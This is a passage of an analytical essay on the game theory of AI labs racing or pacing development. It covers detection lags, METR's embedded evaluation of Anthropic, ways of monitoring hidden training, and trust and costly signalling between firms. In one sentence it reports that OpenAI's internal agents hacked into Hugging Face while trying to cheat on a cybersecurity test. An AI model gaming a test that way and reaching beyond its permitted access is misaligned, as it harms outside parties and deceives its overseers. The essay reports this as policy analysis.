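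Better safety work may also encourage firms to race. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the three labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs had kept to their old speed. Delay is valuable in Gan's model because it gives safety research time to make later systems less dangerous. When labs do more safety research, less danger is left for another month of delay to remove. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, better safety work raises the speed at which firms can advance without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. Which model fits better depends on whether safety research makes a given pace completely safe or only less dangerous.

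### Losses beyond profit

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs firms only their future profits. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account. Executives' fear for their own lives would presumably have the same effect, as would liability that could still be at least partly enforced after a disaster.

In the race between states described earlier, however, the prospect of shared ruin deterred neither side. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains that the cost of ruin cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the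 difference to their players choosing before the race begins, whereas the players in Tan's model are already racing and assume the other side is too.

Both situations occur between the two cutoffs of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms may pace or race at the same level of risk depending on what they expect. Tan's cancellation also applies to a follower there, because its slowdown doesn't change the hazard. It doesn't apply to a leader, whose slowdown makes everyone safer, if only temporarily. A larger loss should therefore lower both cutoffs, though the paper doesn't prove either effect.

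### Uncertain risk and new competitors

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. Real firms don't, and uncertainty can favour racing even when the average risk is unchanged. Suppose that in the example the hazard above the safety threshold is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average, 0.6, is above the lower cutoff of 0.5. But racing forever is now worth 0.406, more than the 0.4 from pacing, so pacing can't last. The possibility that racing is harmless adds more to the value of racing than the possibility of a high hazard takes away, because a disaster can't cost a firm more than the profits it would have earned. This calculation extends the paper's formulas to a case that its theorems don't cover.

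Firms may also disagree about the risk. Permanent pacing can last only if both firms prefer it to racing, so it would depend on the firm with the lower estimate. More evidence of danger would help restraint most if it persuaded that firm. Where both estimates fall between the cutoffs, each firm would still have to guess what the other believes, much as in the global games described earlier.

Finally, the model has no new entrants. If a newcomer races until it reaches the threshold and then paces, the firms already there can keep pacing. If they expect it to keep racing, their restraint reduces the risk only temporarily, and their position is much like that of the leader that earned 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. They would then race from the start at any risk between the cutoffs. Above the upper cutoff, they might still slow down until the newcomer caught up. An agreement between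 today's leading firms therefore depends on how soon another firm could overtake them.

Furman expects the United States and China to keep learning from and copying each other's advances, which would bring newcomers to the frontier sooner. But copying also reduces what a firm gains by pushing ahead. In the extreme case Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead of the others and all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real releases are delayed and incomplete, which restores part of the reward for speed. They also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model doesn't include.

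## How quickly must hidden development be detected?

Pacing at moderate risk depends on each firm learning soon enough that its rival has started to race. In the last section's model, firms learn this at once. But AI companies use models internally before the public hears of them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms whose capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, after they develop it. The rival sees the new capability only after the lag, which is also when the capability starts to earn profits and add to the risk of disaster.

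According to the paper's fourth proposition, firms can't sustain pacing at any detection lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L*. Racing by both firms is an equilibrium at any lag, so fast detection can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

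### The longest lag that pacing survives

With a constant hazard h, L* comes from comparing the value of pacing with the value of racing in secret. As before, r is the discount rate, g is the speed of safety, and a firm's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's. Payoffs are per unit of current profit, counted from when the first hidden capability comes into use.

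1. Pacing forever is worth P0 = 1/(r − g(a − b)).
2. A firm that races in secret pulls ahead of a pacing rival for a time L. Discounting and the risk of disaster outweigh its growth, so its expected profits decline at the rate A = r − a + bg + h.
3. When the rival finds out, it races too. Expected profits then decline faster, at the rate B = r − a + b + h, but the firm that cheated keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for good.

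Secret racing is worth 1/A − (1/A − 1/B)e^(−AL) in total. With no lag this equals 1/B, the value of an open race. As the lag grows it rises towards 1/A, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Setting it equal to P0 gives

L* = (1/A) ln[(1/A − 1/B) / (1/A − P0)].

The paper gives no figures for L*, but they can be calculated from its formula. With a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, L* is zero at the lower cutoff, h = 0.5. It rises to about 0.35 units of time at h = 0.8 and 0.61 at h = 0.9, and grows without limit as h approaches 1, where racing in secret doesn't benefit a firm even if its rival never finds out.

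If the firms discount profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, the same formula with the earlier values a = 1, b = 0.8 and g = 0.5 gives the following limit in months.

| Annual chance of disaster from racing | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 months |
| 14% | 3.8 months |
| 18% | 7.7 months |
| 26% | 17 months |
| 33% | 33 months |

Near the lower cutoff, pacing is worth barely more than an open race, so a lead of a few weeks is enough to tempt a firm to develop in secret. More patient firms can tolerate a longer detection lag. At an 18% annual chance of disaster, the limit is about 14 months with a discount rate of 0.3 and under four months with a rate of 1.

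A firm can shorten the lag without releasing its models sooner if its rival learns of the development earlier. If profits and risk still begin only at release, the formula is the same, with L as the time until the rival responds. L includes the time an evaluator takes to write a report and the time the rival takes to decide how to respond.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until release is doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If the danger starts during development, a firm that races secretly faces disaster sooner and so has less incentive to do it, but detection may come too late to protect everyone else.

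### Slow, missed and false reports

No real monitor catches every violation, but the formula can be extended to show how reliable one has to be. Suppose that racing carries an 18% annual chance of disaster, as in the third row of the table, and that without a monitor a rival would learn of a secret race only when the resulting model came out a year later. A monitor that reports within three months deters secret racing if it catches at least 46% of cases. If it takes six months, it must catch 70%. If it takes eight months, even certain detection isn't enough. A monitor that misses half of all violations but reports within three months can therefore be more useful than one that catches them all but takes eight months.

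Inspections on known dates are less effective than their frequency suggests, because a firm can start racing the day after one. If inspections are quarterly and each report takes a month to write, racing can go undetected for up to four months.

False alarms also shorten the tolerable lag, because they make pacing less valuable to both firms. If false alarms occurred once a decade on average and any one of them set off a permanent race, the limit in this example would fall from 7.7 months to about six. If they occurred every two years on average, it would fall to about three and a half months. A monitor that reports sooner but on weaker evidence may therefore not help.

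### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An evaluator working inside a company can see a change in the pace of development well before it shows in any product. The most detailed test of such access is an investigation by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

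*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's summary of the information it received from Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power used in training, records of how efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys and data on code. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

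METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. An earlier estimate had been 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the new figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have believed that the underlying rate of progress was unchanged apart from one jump.

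Inside access therefore gave only a rough estimate of something rivals would have wanted to know. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and their view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as more data arrived. The findings would have been good evidence of a breach if two companies had agreed to develop no faster than before, but would have left room for dispute if the agreed limit had been 1.5 times the earlier pace. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate progress on other work.

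The acceleration itself leaves monitors less time. Suppose both firms in the illustration developed twice as fast, safety research kept up, and the annual chance of disaster stayed at 18%. Each firm would give up twice as much growth by pacing, and the longest tolerable lag would fall from 7.7 months to zero.

Rivals learned of three hidden Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, within about three months of the end of each model's training, though training would have begun earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report on 14 August, which covered events up to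 15 July. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, described all three models.

An evaluator can also work for several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents inside the companies, but each company could use the same arrangement to learn whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace. The study period ended on 16 March and the report appeared on 19 May, so a change on the first day would have stayed hidden from readers for three months. In the illustration, a three-month delay is short enough if racing carries an 18% annual chance of disaster, but too long if the chance is 11%.

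### The evidence that readers couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR said that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter.

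Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is pacing needs a reliable verdict but not the methods that would help it race.

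However, the reliability of the verdict depends on the evaluator's access and independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A company's account of its own pace is much less useful to an evaluator than access to the data behind it.

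### Promised and actual access

McCandlish described METR's investigation as separate from the embedded evaluator programme that Anthropic had promised as part of its call to pace the frontier. That programme began to take shape in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

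Other evaluators start with less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish, so its rivals can't rely on them for a timely warning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the pledge. The projects are short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones a rival would most want to know about. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI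 is following its own safety practices.

Apollo's terms show how a company can delay a finding without suppressing it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A rival would then know that something was unconfirmed, but not whether to respond.

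The companies limit access mainly because the information most relevant to risk is often their most valuable intellectual property. CNA cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Mowshowitz, reviewing a later essay by Amodei, accepts that even a well-meaning company has such secrets, and that protecting them makes full access expensive and inconvenient. An organisation that holds several rivals' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

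Independence is also a problem, because companies choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide points out that the arrangement is voluntary. It also notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

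### Chips, training runs and employees

Monitoring chips and data centres requires less trust in people. Large-scale training needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a new data centre is visible from the air long before it opens. Outsiders can therefore see a firm preparing to expand months or years ahead, but they can't easily tell what the chips are doing once they are running. Heavy use might mean a secret training run or a successful product, so relying on power consumption alone would produce many false alarms.

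Firms could declare each large training run in advance, with its size, location and dates. An inspector could then compare the declarations with records of chip use and ask about any mismatch. This could expose a hidden run within days if the records were continuous and accurate. A firm might still evade detection by renting chips elsewhere, splitting a run into pieces too small to declare, or describing training as work for customers. The inspector could also mistake a run that failed and restarted for an undeclared one.

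METR's findings show a more basic weakness in monitoring only chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. A monitor that measured only chips would have recorded the usual growth in computing power while the company's rate of progress doubled. Such a monitor can enforce a limit on computing power, but a promise to pace also covers better algorithms and the growing use of AI in research, and somebody has to see inside the company to check those.

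Employees can already detect hidden development, probably sooner than any other source. They may hear of an order to speed up on the day managers give it, before it affects chip use or test scores. But a company can confine a secret project to a small team, and an employee who sees only part of a project may mistake routine work for a breach. A report from one employee is also hard for a rival to check.

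Fear of dismissal is another obstacle. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside safety group. Mowshowitz thinks this may discourage others from talking to evaluators, whether or not the dismissals were justified. METR has asked AI companies to allow private interviews, which could help. An employee could make a claim without accusing the company publicly, and the evaluator could check it against internal records before passing on a warning.

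### Conduct and capability

Knowing whether a rival has sped up is different from knowing how close it is to winning. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that this effect depends on how decisive a small lead is.

Emery and colleagues model two firms or states that choose between safety and performance. A lead in performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the more a small lead raises that chance, the more decisive the race. When capabilities are revealed, competitors who are far apart compete less, but those who are close sacrifice safety for performance. The model shows that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, and is often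 safer in less decisive ones.

An example shows both effects. Suppose capability lies between 0 and 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and only the winner's safety affects the risk. Performance is capability minus safety, and the chance of winning follows a logistic curve, with a lead of 0.1 in performance giving a 73% chance. If neither competitor knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of about 0.58, and the risk of disaster is 42%. If they learn that they are equally capable, both cut their safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If they learn that one has a capability of 1 and the other of 0, the leader chooses about 0.9 and the risk falls to 18%. If a lead of 0.1 instead gives only a 55% chance of winning, two competitors who know they are equally capable both choose full safety.

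The loser's safety can matter too, because its technology may cause harm. Emery and colleagues find that the risk rises as more of it depends on the loser's safety. Losers tend to be less capable and to have cut more corners, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

Like the labs in Gan's model, these competitors choose once and can't respond to each other. Publishing capabilities is less dangerous when firms can see a rival speed up and respond in time. An evaluator could reduce the danger by telling rivals only whether a company had kept to an agreed pace. In practice, it is hard to separate information about compliance from information about capabilities. METR could judge Anthropic's pace only by measuring its capabilities, and competitors could see from the published estimate how quickly Anthropic was advancing.

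Secrecy can also lead developers to choose speed over safety. Emery and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, during which Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay for more calculations. They attribute the decision to favor speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

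## How can a firm convince rivals that it will match their restraint?

A firm that is considering stopping before its rival does needs to know whether the rival will follow, but it can only detect what the rival has already done. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out how much trust in its rival a firm needs before it will stop, and how that amount depends on the speed of detection.

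Two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of a disaster never falls as the leader advances. Only development can cause a disaster, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built without that risk.

### When firms see each other stop

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If a firm's rival stops when both are at the same technology level, the firm can still raise its profits by continuing, but it does best to stop once profits would grow by a smaller percentage than the hazard. The first technology level at which this happens is an upper limit on how far the race can go. A firm that reaches this level knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, and it prefers that outcome to continuing.

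There is also a lower limit, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. Competing firms go at least this far because, in the model, a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less worthwhile. They stop either at different times below the upper limit or together at it. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where firms compete over shares of a prize, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of technology. In another, where better technology lowers production costs, they are 0.51 and 0.59.

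These results assume that firms cannot resume development after stopping. If they could, threats to resume might keep a race going beyond the upper limit or persuade firms to stop earlier. The results also assume that the danger ends when development does. If a background risk remained, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing, and a uniformly higher risk would prolong the race because firms would have less of a future to protect.

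### When the news arrives late

A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and it remains exposed to disaster in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh let the news arrive after a random delay. In their main example, a and b are again the rates at which a firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink with its rival's, r is the discount rate, and h is a constant hazard. Because h is greater than a, both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other do it. But racing forever is also an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

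(h − a + b) / (ra).

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 15 units of time. With any shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because the firm that stops later gains a lead during the delay. The firms may therefore wait for each other, but a shorter delay leaves less to gain by stopping second, so the expected wait shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

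### Three zones of trust

Now suppose some firms would never stop, whatever their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though it might simply not believe in the danger. Let p be the probability that a rival is willing to stop, and let w be the rate at which news arrives, so the average delay is 1/w. The table uses the numbers above to give a firm's payoffs per unit of current profit, with time measured in years.

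| What happens | Payoff | 4-year delay | 1-year delay | 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | Race = 1/(r + h − a + b) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | Alone = 1/(r + h + b) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The firm stops and its rival stops on hearing of it | First = Alone + w(1/r − Alone)/(w + r + h + b) | 2.19 | 4.68 | 7.66 |
| The rival stops and the firm stops on hearing of it | Wait = (r + w)/(r(w + r + h − a)) | 4.12 | 6.88 | 8.91 |
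| Both stop at once | Together = 1/r | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Willing firms can coordinate in two ways. They can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and let the other follow. Each way requires a minimum level of trust, stated here as the odds p/(1 − p):

- to stop together, (Race − Alone) / (Together − Wait)
- to stop first, (Race − Alone) / (First − Race), or no odds at all if First is no greater than Race.

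The numerator in both cases is what a firm loses by stopping if its rival never stops. When firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped, and Together − Wait is what it loses by waiting. When one firm stops first, First − Race is what it gains if its rival follows.

If stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, there are three zones.

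| Trust | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Low (below both thresholds) | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| Intermediate (between them) | Willing firms may stop at once or race forever |
| High (above both) | Willing firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever is at most (threshold for stopping first ÷ odds)² |

With a four-year delay, the threshold probabilities are 7% and 30%. If each firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 19%.

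Faster detection raises the trust in rivals that a firm needs to stop at the same time as them, and lowers the trust it needs to stop first. When the detection delay falls from one year to three months, the first threshold rises from 12% to 29% and the second falls from 11% to 6%. A firm that stops first benefits when its rivals respond sooner. But faster detection also means that a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rivals have stopped, so fewer firms will stop on a common date without that proof.

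Suppose that trust is 8%. If the average delay is more than about two and a half years, willing firms can stop together immediately. If it is between about six months and two and a half years, the firms can't stop together because each is too tempted to wait for proof, and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is less than about six months, one firm can risk stopping first and the other will follow. Better monitoring, which shortens the delay, could therefore lead two firms to race when they would otherwise have stopped, unless it shortens the delay enough for one to stop first.

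Such low levels of trust are enough here only because a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster and the firms care a good deal about the distant future. If the hazard were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, a firm facing a one-year delay would need 58% trust to stop first. Some trust is needed however fast detection is. In the original example, stopping first requires about 5% trust even with instant detection.

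### Can a promise carry information?

A firm could simply promise to hold back if its rivals do, but Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may be worthless even in a stag hunt. In his example, which *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reproduces, R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A firm that means to invest in safety wants its rival to invest, but so does a firm that means to skimp, since it then earns 8 instead of 7, so both would make the same promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

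The argument applies whenever T is greater than P. This is normally true when firms share a danger, because even a careless firm is safer if its rival is careful.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain that talk is most credible when a speaker wants listeners to believe a statement only if it is true. Aumann's promise fails this test, but it is still more believable than a promise in a prisoner's dilemma, because a speaker whose rival believes it does best to keep it, earning 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether the speaker talks before or after deciding. Someone who has already decided to skimp has reason to lie, while someone who speaks first may then choose to do what the listener expects.

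Charness tested this with 162 people in Barcelona, using three games with Aumann's structure. Without messages, players cooperated 35% of the time. When one player sent a message before choosing, senders kept 94% of their promises to cooperate, and 94% of the people who received such a promise cooperated too. When the sender had to choose before writing the message, cooperation after a promise fell to 52%. In a prisoner's dilemma, 80% of senders promised to cooperate, but players defected 90% of the time. Promises don't always work so well in a stag hunt, though. Charness also reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which messages from both players raised cooperation only from 19% to 42%.

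### When talk stops a chain of suspicion

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that talk can help rational players who doubt each other's motives. They model countries deciding whether to arm, but the same reasoning applies to firms deciding whether to skimp on safety.

Suppose two firms each get 0 if both invest in safety, and a firm that invests alone loses 10. Skimping lowers a firm's payoff by c, perhaps by hurting its reputation or staff morale. Its rival can't observe c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9. A firm that skimps while its rival invests also gains 0.1. Only the 1.1% of firms with c below 0.1 would skimp against a rival that was certain to invest.

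Yet this small minority is enough to make every firm skimp. A firm that sees a 1.1% chance of meeting one of them will skimp if its own cost is below 0.21, which raises the share of skimpers to 2.3%. That leads firms with slightly higher costs to skimp too, and so on up to a cost of 9. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, when firms cannot talk to each other, universal skimping is the only equilibrium whenever, for every c, the share of firms with costs below c is at least c divided by the loss from investing alone.

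Now let each firm first say whether it is peaceful or tough. Their equations give the following equilibrium in this example.

| Firm's cost of skimping | Share of firms | What it says | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | 20% | Peaceful | Skimps |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 4% | Tough | Invests if its rival also says it is tough, otherwise skimps |
| Above 2.2 | 76% | Peaceful | Invests if its rival also says it is peaceful, otherwise skimps |

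Firms in the first row with costs between 0.1 and 1.8 would invest after two "tough" messages, but they never send one. A firm in the middle group cares most about making the same choice as its rival. When it admits that it is tough, it can no longer lull its rival, but it learns exactly what the rival will do. Its admission also breaks the chain of suspicion. After two peaceful messages, a firm with a cost just above 2.2 no longer has to worry about rivals with costs just below its own. It puts the chance that its rival is lying at 21%, which is low enough for it to invest.

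With talk, the chance that both firms invest rises from zero to about 58%. If the gain from being the only firm to skimp is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so that about one firm in 900 always skimps, the chance rises to about 82%. Talk is therefore reliable only when firms that always skimp are very rare. These firms make the same promises as cooperative ones, as Hitler did in the 1935 accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. There is also always another equilibrium in which firms ignore each other's messages.

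Talk helps less when firms doubt the facts rather than each other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two countries that are slightly unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, much like the firms in the global game that were unsure of the payoffs. Without talk, neither country ever cooperates. This is still true when one side can send messages from a finite set, and under some conditions it is true even when both sides can send messages. A firm can't settle how dangerous the technology is by saying it will match its rival's restraint.

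### Why an equal cost doesn't separate firms

A costly act might be more convincing than a promise. Suppose a conditional cooperator has R = 10, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 1, while a free-rider has the same payoffs except that T = 12. A rival facing either type will invest if it trusts the firm and skimp if it doesn't.

The conditional cooperator gains R − P = 5 from being trusted, because it moves from mutual skimping to mutual investment. The free-rider gains T − P = 7, because it can skimp while the rival invests. Both will perform an act that costs each of them 4, but only the free-rider will perform one that costs each of them 6. An act that costs both the same amount therefore can't identify the conditional cooperator, however large the cost.

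| Cost to conditional cooperator | Cost to free-rider | Who performs the act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Both |
| 6 | 6 | Only the free-rider |
| 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 3 | 8 | Only the conditional cooperator |

To separate the firms, the act must cost the conditional cooperator less than 5 and the free-rider more than 7. The gap between the two costs must therefore exceed 2, which is the free-rider's gain from skimping, T − R.

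When firms compete repeatedly, burning money can reveal how long a firm intends to cooperate. If a firm values each period at 0.8 times the one before, years of mutual investment are worth 25 more to it than years of mutual skimping. A firm that plans to skimp immediately still gains only 7, because its rival will stop trusting it after one period. Burning 10 would therefore be worthwhile only for a firm that plans to keep investing. Near the end of a race, however, burning money reveals little.

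Slantchev (2004), writing about military mobilisation, distinguishes sinking costs, which a country incurs whatever happens, from tying its hands, which changes what it will want to do later. A firm could tie its hands by depositing money that it would lose if it skimped. With a deposit of 3, a free-rider facing an investing rival would earn 9 instead of 12 from skimping, so it would prefer to invest and earn 10. The free-rider would be willing to make the deposit, so the deposit wouldn't reveal which kind of firm it was, but its rival wouldn't need to know because either kind would now match its investment.

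### Small steps that each side can match

The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that two sides could build trust by cooperating on something small before risking anything larger. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that such reassurance works if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of his model. Both players choose whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then choose again for higher or lower stakes. The right first-round stakes are those at which only a sincere player will cooperate. If the stakes are too high, a sincere player is afraid to cooperate, and if they are too low, a free-rider also cooperates in order to exploit the other player in the second round.

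In their version, both kinds of player gain equally from being trusted in the second round, and a suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other at the start. If each player thinks the other is 33% likely to be sincere, the first round's stakes must be between 0.67 and 2 times the second's. If that likelihood is 10%, the range is 0.2 to 0.25 times.

In the previous example, free-riders are harder to tell apart from conditional cooperators because they gain more from being trusted. If each firm thinks the other is 30% likely to be a conditional cooperator, neither will invest at full stakes, since the threshold is 57%. But a first step at 62% to 79% of full stakes would reveal which type each firm is. If each firm thinks that likelihood is below about 21%, no first step can do this, because any step large enough to make a free-rider reveal itself is too risky for a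 conditional cooperator. A longer series of steps might still help if some free-riders revealed themselves at each step.

In a laboratory test with 321 people, Yoder and Haynes found that pairs of sincere players cooperated most in the second round when the first step was medium-sized, as the model predicts. But when initial trust was low, these pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even with a medium-sized first step.

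Two AI companies could use this method by each delaying a training run for a month, checking that the other had done the same, and then agreeing to a longer delay. They could not build up to the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin* this way, because it is all or nothing. Strict matching also makes cooperation less informative about what players want, because it gives even hostile players a reason to cooperate, according to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*. A company that has matched every small step may be waiting until it has more to gain by breaking the agreement.

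### Pledges, delays, inspections and laws

An act of restraint is good evidence of sincerity only if it costs a free-rider enough more than it costs a sincere firm.

| Act | Cost to a sincere firm | Cost to an insincere firm |
|---|---|---|
| Published pledge | Little, unless rivals skimp and it has to back out | Little unless someone catches it breaking the pledge |
| Delayed release | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead | The same, or less if it keeps developing in secret |
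| Opened premises | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | The same, plus the likely loss of its chance to cheat |
| Support for binding law | Lobbying, and the cost of safety it was willing to pay for anyway | Lobbying, and the loss of its chance to free-ride if the law passes |

A published pledge is cheap talk when nothing happens to a firm that breaks it. It works more like a deposit if a breach would drive away staff or customers or expose the firm to a lawsuit. In the example, a guaranteed loss of more than 2 would be enough. A firm can easily break a vague pledge without penalty, so it helps to state what the firm will limit, by how much and until when. A sincere firm can also make its pledge conditional on its rivals' conduct, but the conditions must be easy to check, or a free-rider could always claim that its rivals had broken them first.

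Publicity has risks. In the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), costly private reassurance makes conflict less likely to begin. But if these attempts have a small chance of leaking, a public record of failed reconciliation can make conflicts last longer. Firms may therefore do better to explore an agreement through an intermediary before announcing it, as far as competition law allows.

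A delayed release alone is often weak evidence that a firm will match its rivals' restraint, because it often costs a free-rider just as much money. It may cost the free-rider less if its product wasn't ready or if it uses the time to develop the next one. A delay is more informative when the firm also pauses development and lets others verify the pause, because a free-rider would then give up some of the lead it hoped to gain. Other people's reactions can also make bluffing less worthwhile. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* finds that leaders' statements can become credible when markets make sufficiently costly adjustments in expectation of cooperation.

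Opening premises to inspectors comes closest to what the example requires, because inspection mainly threatens a firm with something to hide. Suppose inspection costs either firm 2 in staff time and exposed secrets. The conditional cooperator still gains 3 by winning its rival's trust. The free-rider gains nothing if inspectors expose it before it can profit from skimping, so it will refuse inspection if the chance of such exposure is above 5/7, or about 71%. If inspectors had less access, both firms might accept them, and accepting would then prove little. Inspection can also shorten the detection lag, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

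A firm that supports a binding law may be a conditional cooperator, but a free-rider can also have good reason to support one. If its rival would otherwise skimp, an enforced law raises the free-rider's payoff from 5 to 10. The law lowers its payoff, from 12 to 10, only if the rival would have invested anyway. Support for a law, like Hassabis's remark about a pause, therefore shows only that a firm prefers mutual investment to mutual skimping, and even this is doubtful if the firm expects the bill to fail or hopes for an exemption. Support is more convincing when it makes a strict law more likely to pass and the law would bind the firm at least as tightly as its rivals. If the law passes and regulators enforce it, rivals no longer have to rely on the firm's sincerity.

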